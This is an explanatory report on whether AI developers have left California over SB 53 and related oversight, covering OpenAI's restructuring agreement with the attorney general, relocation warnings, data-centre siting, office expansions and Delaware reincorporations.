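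The state evidently did not need an AI statute to sue a frontier developer. The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which are both far older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law allows suits over business practices that break other laws.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued five companies under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas, but the plaintiffs sued it in San Francisco with the others. Any of the five might still persuade the court to dismiss the case. Even so, for a company deciding whether to leave California,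 SB 53 may be a smaller legal risk than the state's older laws, which it could face for as long as it does business there.

### No departures, under a light law

A news search through December 2026 found no case of an AI company leaving California over SB 53. The search doesn't settle whether a developer has withheld a model from Californians or incorporated elsewhere because of the law. The evidence on those two questions is weaker, because companies can do either quietly or give another reason.

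The result is evidence against the prediction that SB 53 would drive developers out. It is much weaker evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had, because that bill would have required far more of them. Under the vetoed bill, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before starting to train it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor.

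SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million. A company that tolerates SB 53 might therefore not have tolerated SB 1047.

The strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. If legislatures pass only laws that developers can live with, no developer will leave because of them, and nobody will learn how strict a law would have to be to make one leave.

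SB 53 also has not been in force for long. A laboratory needs more than eleven months to find a building in another state and move its researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still deciding how detailed the frameworks should be and how it will sort through incident reports. The law could become more burdensome as the state settles these questions.

California's newer audit laws don't change the test much. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on "kill switches" for shutting models down. Laws requiring either would be much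 closer to SB 1047.

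## Was OpenAI going to leave California in 2025?

OpenAI probably wasn't going to leave, although its executives seem to have talked about it. On September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, the Wall Street Journal reported that company leaders had discussed moving out of California as a last resort. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and seven weeks later it signed an agreement to keep its headquarters in the state.

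The dispute behind the report was about charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed two state attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Its letter to Newsom that August about AI safety rules was a separate matter, and SB 53 would have applied to the company regardless of how the restructuring turned out.

### A charity that owned a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and it registered to do business in California a month later. Its founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. This history comes from the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders sent to Bonta that April.

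Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a capped profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing it with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may also pursue other goals, and ending the nonprofit's control. The new company would not cap investors' profits, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out. The coalition asked Bonta to halt the plan and have the charitable assets transferred to an independent nonprofit. Blue Cross of California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

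OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025. The nonprofit would keep control, and the rest would go ahead as a "recapitalization", in which investors exchange their capped interests for ordinary shares. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring, because investors had made receiving shares a condition. If it failed, they could pull out, which would set back OpenAI's plans for data centres, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Either attorney general could sue to stop the deal or set conditions for it.

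Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because the nonprofit existed under Delaware law, and the attorney general there represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Bonta had a say because California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and neither of them needed an AI statute.

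Safety was relevant to the investigation because OpenAI's charitable purpose was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. A few days before the Journal's report, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the suicides of people who had talked with ChatGPT at length. They wrote that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (quoted in Asianet Newsable). The investigation could therefore lead to safety conditions for OpenAI that no California law imposed on other AI companies.

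### The September report

The Journal relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to a summary by SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, executives were "rattled" by the opposition, which was stronger than they had expected, and had floated leaving the state if the attorney general's investigation got worse. Besides the coalition, Meta and Elon Musk wanted the conversion blocked, and each had a rival AI business.

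Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave". Executives could still have discussed leaving, so this statement contradicts the Wall Street Journal's report less than the headline suggests. Accounts differ on what a spokesperson told the Journal. SFist reports that the spokesperson denied OpenAI was considering relocation at all, while The Decoder reports only that the company said it had no concrete plans.

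Nobody at OpenAI said publicly that the company might leave. A leak can pressure a regulator just as well as an open threat, and Bonta would certainly have seen the story. But it isn't known who spoke to the Journal or why. The source could have been an executive who wanted to worry Bonta, or an employee who opposed moving and hoped publicity would stop it.

None of these accounts names a building or a city that OpenAI had looked at. Hoodline, a local site that uses AI to help write its articles, put the company's offices in Mission Bay at nearly 800,000 square feet, including 486,600 sublet from Uber and another 315,000 added in 2024. A company seriously preparing to leave would normally have stopped adding offices, although it could sublet the ones it had.

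### What Altman told Bonta

In October 2025 Sam Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. The Journal described the same conversation in more detail. According to Malik's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*, Altman told Bonta on a mid-October call that he preferred to keep the company in California. Even if Bonta blocked the restructuring, Altman said, OpenAI would not move away or take the state to court.

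This is compatible with the September report, since executives may have discussed leaving in the summer, decided against it, and never raised it with the attorney general. The report fits less well with another detail in Malik's account, that OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to California's economy. Malik calls this "a subtle hint" that losing the company would mean losing jobs and capital. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also called Bonta to stress that OpenAI was still in the city. Altman had helped lead Lurie's transition team after the 2024 election.

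Large employers talk about their jobs when they want something from a state, and Malik quotes no message in which OpenAI made its jobs conditional on Bonta's decision. Altman's statement is probably accurate if he meant only that he made no explicit threat to Bonta. It is harder to believe that the possibility of leaving played no part in the negotiations, since the agreement that ended them begins with a promise to stay.

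The promise also came at a useful time, because OpenAI had given formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13 and Bonta was prepared to sue. The promise gave him something to announce, and it only required OpenAI to rule out a move that it probably didn't want to make.

### Would moving have worked?

If OpenAI had moved its headquarters to Austin that autumn, Jennings would have kept her authority over the nonprofit, because it would still have been a Delaware corporation and she would still have represented its beneficiaries. If OpenAI had also reincorporated the nonprofit in Texas, it would have been taking a charity out of her state during her review, and she could have gone to court over that too.

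OpenAI could not easily have escaped California's authority by leaving the state. California's charity supervision law covers nonprofits incorporated in other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI did both in 2025. Moving its laboratory would have taken a year or more, while Bonta could have sued within days. The investors also had deadlines, and a relocation would have added a second lawsuit, or at least another issue to the first, while the $19 billion was still pending.

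The coalition argued that California's authority also rested on OpenAI's history, because the nonprofit had "amassed its charitable assets in California" and had little contact with Delaware. Under the California cases the coalition cited, a charity that organizes and operates in the state holds all its assets in trust for its charitable purposes. Bonta could therefore have argued that the assets OpenAI had accumulated over ten years would remain in trust even if it left the state.

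That argument is weaker on California's authority over charities incorporated elsewhere. The petition cites *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 case in which a California appeals court applied California law to a Delaware company based in the state. The case concerned the dismissal of a chief executive, not a charity, so it supports the petition only by analogy. If OpenAI had moved everything out and then built up new assets in Texas for several years, California would have had difficulty claiming those new assets. But that would not have helped OpenAI in 2025, when it needed its deal approved.

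Leaving made little sense as a legal manoeuvre, but the possibility could put political pressure on California officials. SFist noted that a departure would embarrass Newsom, who was preparing a possible run for president and did not want California to look hostile to business. The pressure would have worked only if Bonta or Newsom believed OpenAI might leave even though doing so would hurt the company badly and gain it very little.

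### The promise to stay

Bonta and OpenAI ended the dispute on October 27, 2025. Bonta agreed in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) not to object to the recapitalization, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was complete and that nothing material changed. The next day he announced that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)), which is stronger than the commitment in the memorandum.

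Under paragraph 1, OpenAI will keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and have the new public benefit corporation's headquarters there too. This commitment is "subject to the NFP Board's ability to advance the mission" (NFP means the nonprofit) and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law, so the directors could move the headquarters if they concluded that the mission or their duties required it. The commitment has no end date, but the paragraph doesn't define a headquarters or set a minimum number of employees. OpenAI could put its next big laboratory in Texas and still comply, as long as the main executive office stayed in California. The memorandum mentions more hiring and more offices in California only in its introductory clauses, which describe the background to a deal and don't normally create duties.

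Under paragraph 19(d), the nonprofit must give Attorney General Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, or it doesn't count as filed. A complete notice that reaches Bonta's office at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts as filed on Monday, and the nonprofit may consent three weeks later. In the meantime, Bonta can ask for more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

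Attorney General Bonta gets three weeks' notice of a headquarters move, but he can't block it. No paragraph forbids the move or requires his approval. The drafters did include approval rights elsewhere, requiring the public benefit corporation to get the nonprofit's written consent before it sells its main assets or changes its mission.

Bonta could use that time to go to court. Both sides agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes under the memorandum. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, so moving to Austin would not cancel it. Bonta would argue that OpenAI had promised to stay. OpenAI would answer that its directors had judged the move good for the mission, and courts usually defer to directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly. To win, Bonta would probably need evidence that the directors had another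 reason for moving, such as avoiding his oversight.

In paragraph 6, OpenAI also accepted a statement that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". This could matter more than the notice period, because the wording is close to the legal test for California's supervision. If the nonprofit later left the state, it would find it awkward to deny that the assets it held in 2025 were in California.

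Under paragraph 19, the duty to give notice begins when the nonprofit is about to consent, but paragraph 7 doesn't list relocation among the decisions for which the public benefit corporation needs the nonprofit's consent. A lawyer could therefore argue that the corporation may move its headquarters without consent or notice. Acting on that reading would be risky, because paragraph 19(d) expressly covers the corporation's headquarters and the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors.

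The list in paragraph 19 does not include a change in the state of incorporation. OpenAI would have to tell Bonta about a new charter that changed the mission or reduced the nonprofit's rights, but perhaps not about converting to a Nevada company if both stayed the same. Delaware is more likely to receive notice. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, and the commitments she obtained include advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which should cover reincorporation. Most of her other conditions match California's, including a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. None of her published conditions concerns the headquarters, which was never in Delaware.

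### Objections to the deal

Critics focused on who would make the decisions and paid little attention to the headquarters clause. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, had wanted an independent charity to take over the assets. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could sit on both boards. Another member, Orson Aguilar, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lead lawyer complained of a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to keep fighting it in court.

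The objection about overlapping boards applies to the promise to stay, because Paragraph 1 relies on the nonprofit's directors to decide whether leaving would serve the mission. Nearly all of them also have duties to a company whose investors might prefer another state. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not named one. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

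But the same review contains some evidence that the nonprofit has used its powers over the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and had met no resistance. Critics still doubt that the nonprofit has the staff to oversee the company properly.

### The position in late 2026

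OpenAI has not moved its headquarters or changed its state of incorporation. In an April 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described its main operating company as a Delaware company with its principal place of business in San Francisco. The restructuring replaced some of the entities, but in a 2026 lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General's Office identifies both the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit's current name) and OpenAI Group PBC as Delaware corporations, and places the Foundation in San Francisco.

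A stock market listing could strain the arrangement. OpenAI has filed confidentially for one, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its special shares, which let it appoint the company's directors, after the listing. If the nonprofit gave them up, it would lose its direct control over where the company goes.

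In November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. Altman had reportedly promised not to leave if Bonta blocked the restructuring, so that promise doesn't strictly apply to this lawsuit. If OpenAI left now, it would have to give Bonta three weeks' notice, and the San Francisco court could still hear the case over what it did before leaving.

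## How many AI companies have left California, and which parts of them moved?

None of the leading AI developers had left California by December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters there. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, but xAI's own head office and engineers are in Palo Alto. The developers have put mainly data centres in other states, and they did so for power, land and speed.

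Some small AI start-ups have surely moved, as young companies often do, but no public register tracks them.

### Ten warnings and their outcomes

The table below has one row for each speaker who warned in 2024 or 2025 that companies, founders or engineers would or might leave California because of its AI laws or its supervision of an AI company. It leaves out speakers who only repeated someone else's warning, such as the House members and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who relied on Lofgren.

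Warnings of general damage don't count either, because an industry can suffer without anyone moving. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047's rules on checking customers were "industry-killing", and NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter predicting that the bill would "badly set back" AI in California.

A warning came true if a company moved its headquarters, research staff or incorporation out of California, or withheld a model from the state, for the reason the speaker gave.

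| Speaker | Type | What was to move | Did the condition arise? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | Prediction | Most AI start-ups | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
| Y Combinator and more than 140 founders (2024) | Prediction | AI talent | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
| Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | Prediction | Technology companies | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
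| Franklin, National Venture Capital Association (2024) | Prediction | AI developers | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
| Chamber of Progress (2024) | Prediction | Technology companies | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
| Lofgren, U.S. House (2024) | Prediction | Incorporation, or the sale of models in California | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
| Kwon, OpenAI (2024) | Prediction | Engineers and entrepreneurs | No: SB 1047 vetoed | Untested |
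| Lehane, OpenAI (2025) | Prediction | Smaller developers | No: SB 53 created no new liability for harms | Untested |
| Albergotti, Semafor (2025) | Prediction | The technology industry | Partly: he was asking mostly about later, stricter laws | No known departure over SB 53 |
| Unnamed people close to OpenAI, Wall Street Journal (2025) | Threat, unconfirmed | OpenAI | No: Bonta did not block the restructuring | Headquarters still in San Francisco |

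None of the ten warnings has come true. Nine were predictions rather than threats. The other was the Journal's report about OpenAI, which relied on unnamed sources, so none of the ten was a threat from a named speaker. OpenAI denied planning to leave.

The total falls to nine if Midha and Ramaswamy, who worked for the same firm, are counted once. It rises to eleven if it includes Bloomberg's 2024 account of OpenAI pausing talks about more San Francisco offices, but that account was about growth, and OpenAI expanded in the city that year anyway.

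None of the ten warnings has come true, but the fourth column shows that the conditions for nine of them never arose, and events have only begun to test Albergotti's. The tally is therefore poor evidence of how a developer would react to a strict law. The people who made the predictions risked little, since no chief executive publicly said that their own AI company would leave.

### Elon Musk's companies

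Musk is the one prominent technology executive who said he would leave California and then moved several headquarters. In May 2020 he threatened to move Tesla's headquarters out of state because a county health order had closed its Fremont factory. In October 2021 he announced that the headquarters would move from Palo Alto to Austin, telling shareholders that Bay Area houses cost too much and that Tesla could grow only so far there.

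Tesla kept building cars in Fremont. In February 2023, it announced a new engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, in Hewlett-Packard's former head office, and Newsom joined Musk for the announcement. Tesla's legal and executive home stayed in Texas, but within about a year of the move, some of its most skilled work was again headquartered in California.

On July 16, 2024, Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, to Starbase in South Texas, and that the social network X would move from San Francisco to Austin. He called AB 1955, which Newsom had signed the day before, the "final straw". The law bars school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a pupil's sexual orientation or gender identity without the pupil's consent. Musk also complained about drug users outside X's building.

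He did not cite an AI rule for any of these moves. SB 1047 was before the Assembly when he made the 2024 announcements, and in August he said California should probably pass it.

X closed its San Francisco headquarters that September and adopted a headquarters address in Bastrop, near Austin. It sent its San Francisco staff to San Jose and Palo Alto, so those jobs stayed in California.

SpaceX similarly moved its headquarters in 2024, but the city of Hawthorne still lists it as the largest local employer, with more than 6,000 staff, according to *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 SpaceX paid $22 million for another six acres there. Several hundred employees live at Starbase with their families. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a prospectus for its stock market listing, describes Hawthorne as the factory for the Falcon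 rockets, the Dragon spacecraft and several engines, and says the company maintains "a corporate presence" there.

xAI is the most useful case, because it is a frontier developer. Musk started it in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX could have moved the laboratory to Texas after the purchase. Instead, it made Palo Alto the corporate headquarters of its AI operations, under a long-term lease. The engineers who design and train Grok, xAI's model, work there. SpaceX told investors that it had chosen the location "to attract and retain top AI research talent". Boswell and colleagues put the offices at nearly 200,000 square feet and found that Musk had been enlarging them since late 2025.

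The lease and the location of the engineers are facts, but the prospectus is weaker evidence of SpaceX's reasons. It was written to attract investors, and SpaceX was unlikely to tell them that its researchers refused to live in Texas. Musk had already moved three headquarters to Texas, where SpaceX practically has its own town, and had openly expressed his dislike of California's politics. If he still finds it worthwhile to keep AI researchers in Palo Alto, a developer with a milder complaint about the state would probably do the same.

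### Headquarters moves before the AI bills

Three other technology companies moved their headquarters out of California within about five months in 2020. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, moved from Palo Alto to Denver that summer. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had complained about intolerance and a "monoculture" in Silicon Valley, where many engineers disliked the company's work for the military and immigration authorities.

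In December Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that it was moving from San Jose to Houston to save costs and recruit talent. It kept its San Jose campus as a technology centre. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) later cited the move in arguing against SB 1047.

Oracle followed days later, moving its headquarters from Redwood City to Austin but keeping its Redwood City offices. It said the change would give employees more flexibility, and that many could choose their office or work from home. In 2024 its chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Nashville would eventually become the headquarters.

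None of the three cited an AI rule, and the timing suggests that the pandemic mattered more than any regulation. Executives had just learned that their staff could work from anywhere, which made an address in a cheaper state easier to justify.

These moves are part of a longer trend. By June 2026 Texas had more Fortune 500 headquarters than California, according to *More Fortune 500 Companies Are Now Based In Texas Rather Than California* (2026), a report by the local radio station KTRH. Scott Baradell, who runs a public relations firm in Dallas, told the station that he found it very difficult to hire employees who live in California. He also mentioned homelessness, crime and red tape, but not AI regulation.

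Opponents of AI laws can fairly argue that burdens on companies add up, as Ramaswamy implied by calling SB 1047 "another government decision" that would push companies out. A company worn down by taxes, employment law and housing costs might leave after one more statute without blaming that statute in particular. If so, counting only the rules that executives cite will understate the effect of regulation. But AI developers in California face the same burdens as other companies there, plus SB 53, and they have been taking more space in the state.

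### Where the data centres went

Developers do much of their training outside California. xAI built its first large computing centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Its second, Colossus II, has buildings in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Together, the two centres have about one gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX plans to train Grok 5 at Colossus II.

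Speed was a large part of Memphis's appeal. xAI put Colossus in an empty Electrolux appliance factory there, so it didn't have to wait for a new building. SpaceX says it brought the first group of machines at Colossus online in 122 days and the first group at Colossus II in 91 days. It compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison favours SpaceX, because retrofitting a factory is quicker than building on empty land.

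Power was just as important. According to Boswell and colleagues, xAI chose Memphis partly for its land and electricity, and chose the Southaven site because it was next to a Tennessee Valley Authority natural gas plant. Colossus II can run entirely on a gas plant that xAI built. At the first Colossus, the company buys electricity from the grid when it can and uses its own generators and batteries when the grid runs short.

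Community groups have sued xAI, accusing it of running gas turbines without the necessary permits. The rules that mattered to these sites, rather than being about AI safety, were about air pollution and construction. California is well known for issuing permits for both slowly, which gives a developer in a hurry good reason to build elsewhere.

OpenAI's best-known training site, in Abilene, Texas, was the first location of Stargate, its data centre venture with Oracle, SoftBank and others. Crusoe began building the campus in 2024, with a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. West Texas had cheap land and plenty of wind power, and Crusoe added gas turbines on the site. Anthropic trains models at a campus Amazon built for it in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Meta is building very large centres in Ohio and Louisiana.

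Local tax breaks can make such places more appealing. SpaceX is planning a chip factory on a site of more than 22,000 acres in Grimes County, Texas, and expects to invest an initial $55 billion. The county has offered it a full tax abatement from 2027 to 2036 in return for a $10 million payment. California would find it hard to match that offer for a plant on a site that large.

None of these developers gave AI safety law as a reason for its choice of site. It would have been a poor reason, since SB 1047 and SB 53 both count training operations wherever the machines are. The data centres did not leave California either, because developers had never built anything of this size there. The state missed out on construction work and property tax, but on few permanent jobs, because a finished data centre employs far fewer people than an office or factory of similar cost.

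A developer's researchers can also work far from its machines. xAI's engineers in Palo Alto are about 1,800 miles from its machines in Memphis. Developers don't need to own the machines either. Boswell and colleagues report that SpaceX has deals to sell computing power to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. A developer can therefore use cheap power in Tennessee without moving any researchers there.

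### Growth in San Francisco

Anthropic has added office space in San Francisco faster than it could fill it. In 2023 it moved into 500 Howard Street, a ten-storey building that Slack had used. In September 2025 it leased about 100,000 square feet across the street, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic expands HQ amid hopes of AI-fueled office rebound* (2025). Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, and Newsom signed SB 53, which the company had endorsed, that same month.

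Anthropic expanded further in San Francisco after the law took effect. Early in 2026 it leased all 25 floors of 300 Howard Street, a 420,000-square-foot tower, and it plans to move its headquarters there in phases in 2027. In one week in April, it leased three floors at 400 Howard Street, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic leases more office space in San Francisco* (2026), and replaced its 240,000-square-foot sublease at 500 Howard with a long-term lease from the owner. CoStar News (2026) counted these two deals as its third and fourth leases of the year.

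The leases total at least 760,000 square feet, not counting the floors at 400 Howard. That is more than three times what Anthropic had in 2023. In October it was considering another 100,000 square feet for a research laboratory in an industrial building about two miles from its headquarters, according to *Anthropic傳擴大發展 租用米慎區工業建築* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報).

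OpenAI had also enlarged its Mission Bay offices before the Journal's report, and smaller companies are growing in San Francisco. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, moved from 11,800 square feet to 70,000 after about a year, according to The Real Deal's *SF’s great AI lease-up continues with latest firm growing nearly sixfold* (2026). Midha expected start-ups like LangChain to relocate under SB 1047, although SB 53 places no duties on companies that don't train frontier models.

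Leases don't show how much these companies would have grown without SB 53. A developer that has just raised billions of dollars needs office space quickly, and its staff already live nearby. A long lease is still a commitment. Anthropic could sublet the space if it left, perhaps at a loss, but executives seriously worried about California's next AI law would probably have signed shorter leases or rented elsewhere.

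In July 2026 Anthropic also finalized a lease on a whole 16-storey building in Manhattan, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). The building has 466,000 square feet, more than the new San Francisco headquarters and far more than the 15,000 Anthropic previously had in New York. California may have missed out on several thousand jobs. The lease fits the warning that companies would expand elsewhere, but it is hard to read as an escape from regulation because New York has passed its own frontier AI law.

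### Google brings its AI leaders to Mountain View

In 2026 Google moved some of its most senior AI staff to California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime leader at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, moved to its Mountain View headquarters and took charge of all of Google's AI research and operations. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding project, moved there from Britain. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had long run it, gave up day-to-day management and stayed in London as DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. These details come from The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report from August.

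In 2023, Google merged two laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, but their researchers kept working on separate continents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places. By the summer of 2026, Google was months late with the most powerful version of its Gemini model, and it wanted the people in charge of Gemini in one place.

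SB 53 had been in force for seven months by then, and it evidently didn't deter Google. The move is weaker evidence about competition among American states, because the staff came from Britain and Google already had its headquarters in Mountain View. Only two of the people who moved are named, and Google still calls London an important hub and has unveiled a new office there.

Even so, Google was free to choose where to gather its AI leaders, and it chose the region where competitors were hiring away its researchers. Two of those competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, are about an hour's drive from Mountain View. Bay Area staff can change employers without moving house, so Google risks losing more of them, but it can recruit from the same companies just as easily.

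### Founders and the billionaire tax

The proposed billionaire tax gave founders a much stronger reason to leave California than any AI law had. Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, 10,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The tax would have applied to people living in the state on January 1, 2026, so anyone hoping to avoid it had to leave ten months before the vote.

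Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were among the billionaires who began cutting ties with California in anticipation of a proposed wealth tax, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years and made an arrangement with Meta that would help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

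Google did not follow its founders, Page and Brin, who could have pressed for a move because together they control a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Google instead gathered its AI leadership in Mountain View. Brin stayed closely involved, and in June he told AI researchers that he liked to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team.

The tax depended on where people lived, so relocating Google would not have saved its founders any money, and the fact that Google stayed doesn't show that it couldn't have moved. The case does show that a founder's address is a bad guide to where a company will be. A billionaire can buy a house in Florida, spend enough time there to satisfy the tax authorities, and leave tens of thousands of employees where they are.

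Losing its richest residents would still hurt California, whose budget relies heavily on their income tax. Opponents of Proposition 40, including Newsom, warned that a one-time tax could cost the state money for years if enough of them left. These opponents could cite actual departures, which opponents of SB 1047 never could.

Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Brin alone had given more than $100 million to the campaign against it. Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). The health workers' union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to pay for healthcare, so the founders who left have a reason to stay away for now.

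## Why do companies leave Delaware, and how is it done?

Companies mostly leave Delaware because their directors and controlling shareholders want more protection from shareholder lawsuits. (A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough voting power to decide, or nearly decide, shareholder votes.) Companies usually leave through a legal conversion, which ends with filings in two states.

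About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *DExit ramp*. Many other states modelled their corporate laws on Delaware's and consult its courts' decisions on new questions. Those decisions are a large part of Delaware's appeal, because a board planning a merger can usually see how a Delaware judge treated a similar deal. Foley's *DExit One Year Later* puts Delaware "decades ahead" of Texas and Nevada in this respect, although Foley lawyers helped produce Texas's new corporate statute.

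Delaware's government depends heavily on the franchise tax these companies pay, and other states have long wanted a share of the business. Bainbridge's *DExit Drivers* names seven states that tried to compete before Nevada did, including New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia.

### The Tesla pay case

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Elon Musk, its chief executive, stock options in twelve blocks, each for 1% of the company's shares. A block vested when Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The package could be worth up to $55.8 billion. Shareholders approved it with 73% of the votes cast, not counting the shares of Musk and his brother. That June a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued on the company's behalf, arguing that the board had overpaid Musk.

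Musk had met every target by the time the Court of Chancery decided the case. On January 30, 2024, its chief judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ordered Tesla to cancel the plan.

Delaware courts normally leave executive pay to directors. They are much stricter when a controlling shareholder is on the other side of a deal, because directors may be afraid to refuse. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but McCormick (2024), in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, found that he controlled Tesla at least for this transaction. He was a "Superstar CEO" with close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. One of them had done business with him for over 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. The chairman of the board's committee testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between the committee and Musk, had been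 Musk's divorce lawyer.

Because Musk controlled the deal, the directors had to show that it met a test called "entire fairness", which covers both how they reached the deal and what the company paid. A fully informed vote by the other shareholders would have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta. But Tesla's proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote, described key directors as independent when they were not, and left out details of how Musk and the board settled the terms. McCormick therefore ruled that the 2018 vote did not shift the burden.

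The directors argued that shareholders had given up about 6% of the company for $600 billion of growth. McCormick found this argument somewhat appealing, but noted that Musk's existing shares earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion Tesla gained, and that he had no intention of leaving. The board had never asked whether it needed the plan to keep him.

On February 1, Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its incorporation to Texas. The board set up a special committee of two directors to study the idea, but one stepped down over possible doubts about his independence. After eight weeks, the remaining director recommended the move and a second vote on the pay plan. Shareholders approved the move and the pay plan in June 2024.

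Tornetta worried that Tesla would use the move to escape the judgment. Tesla assured the court that converting to a Texas corporation would not affect its earlier obligations or the law that applied to earlier events, and McCormick let the vote go ahead. The move to Texas therefore did not restore Musk's pay.

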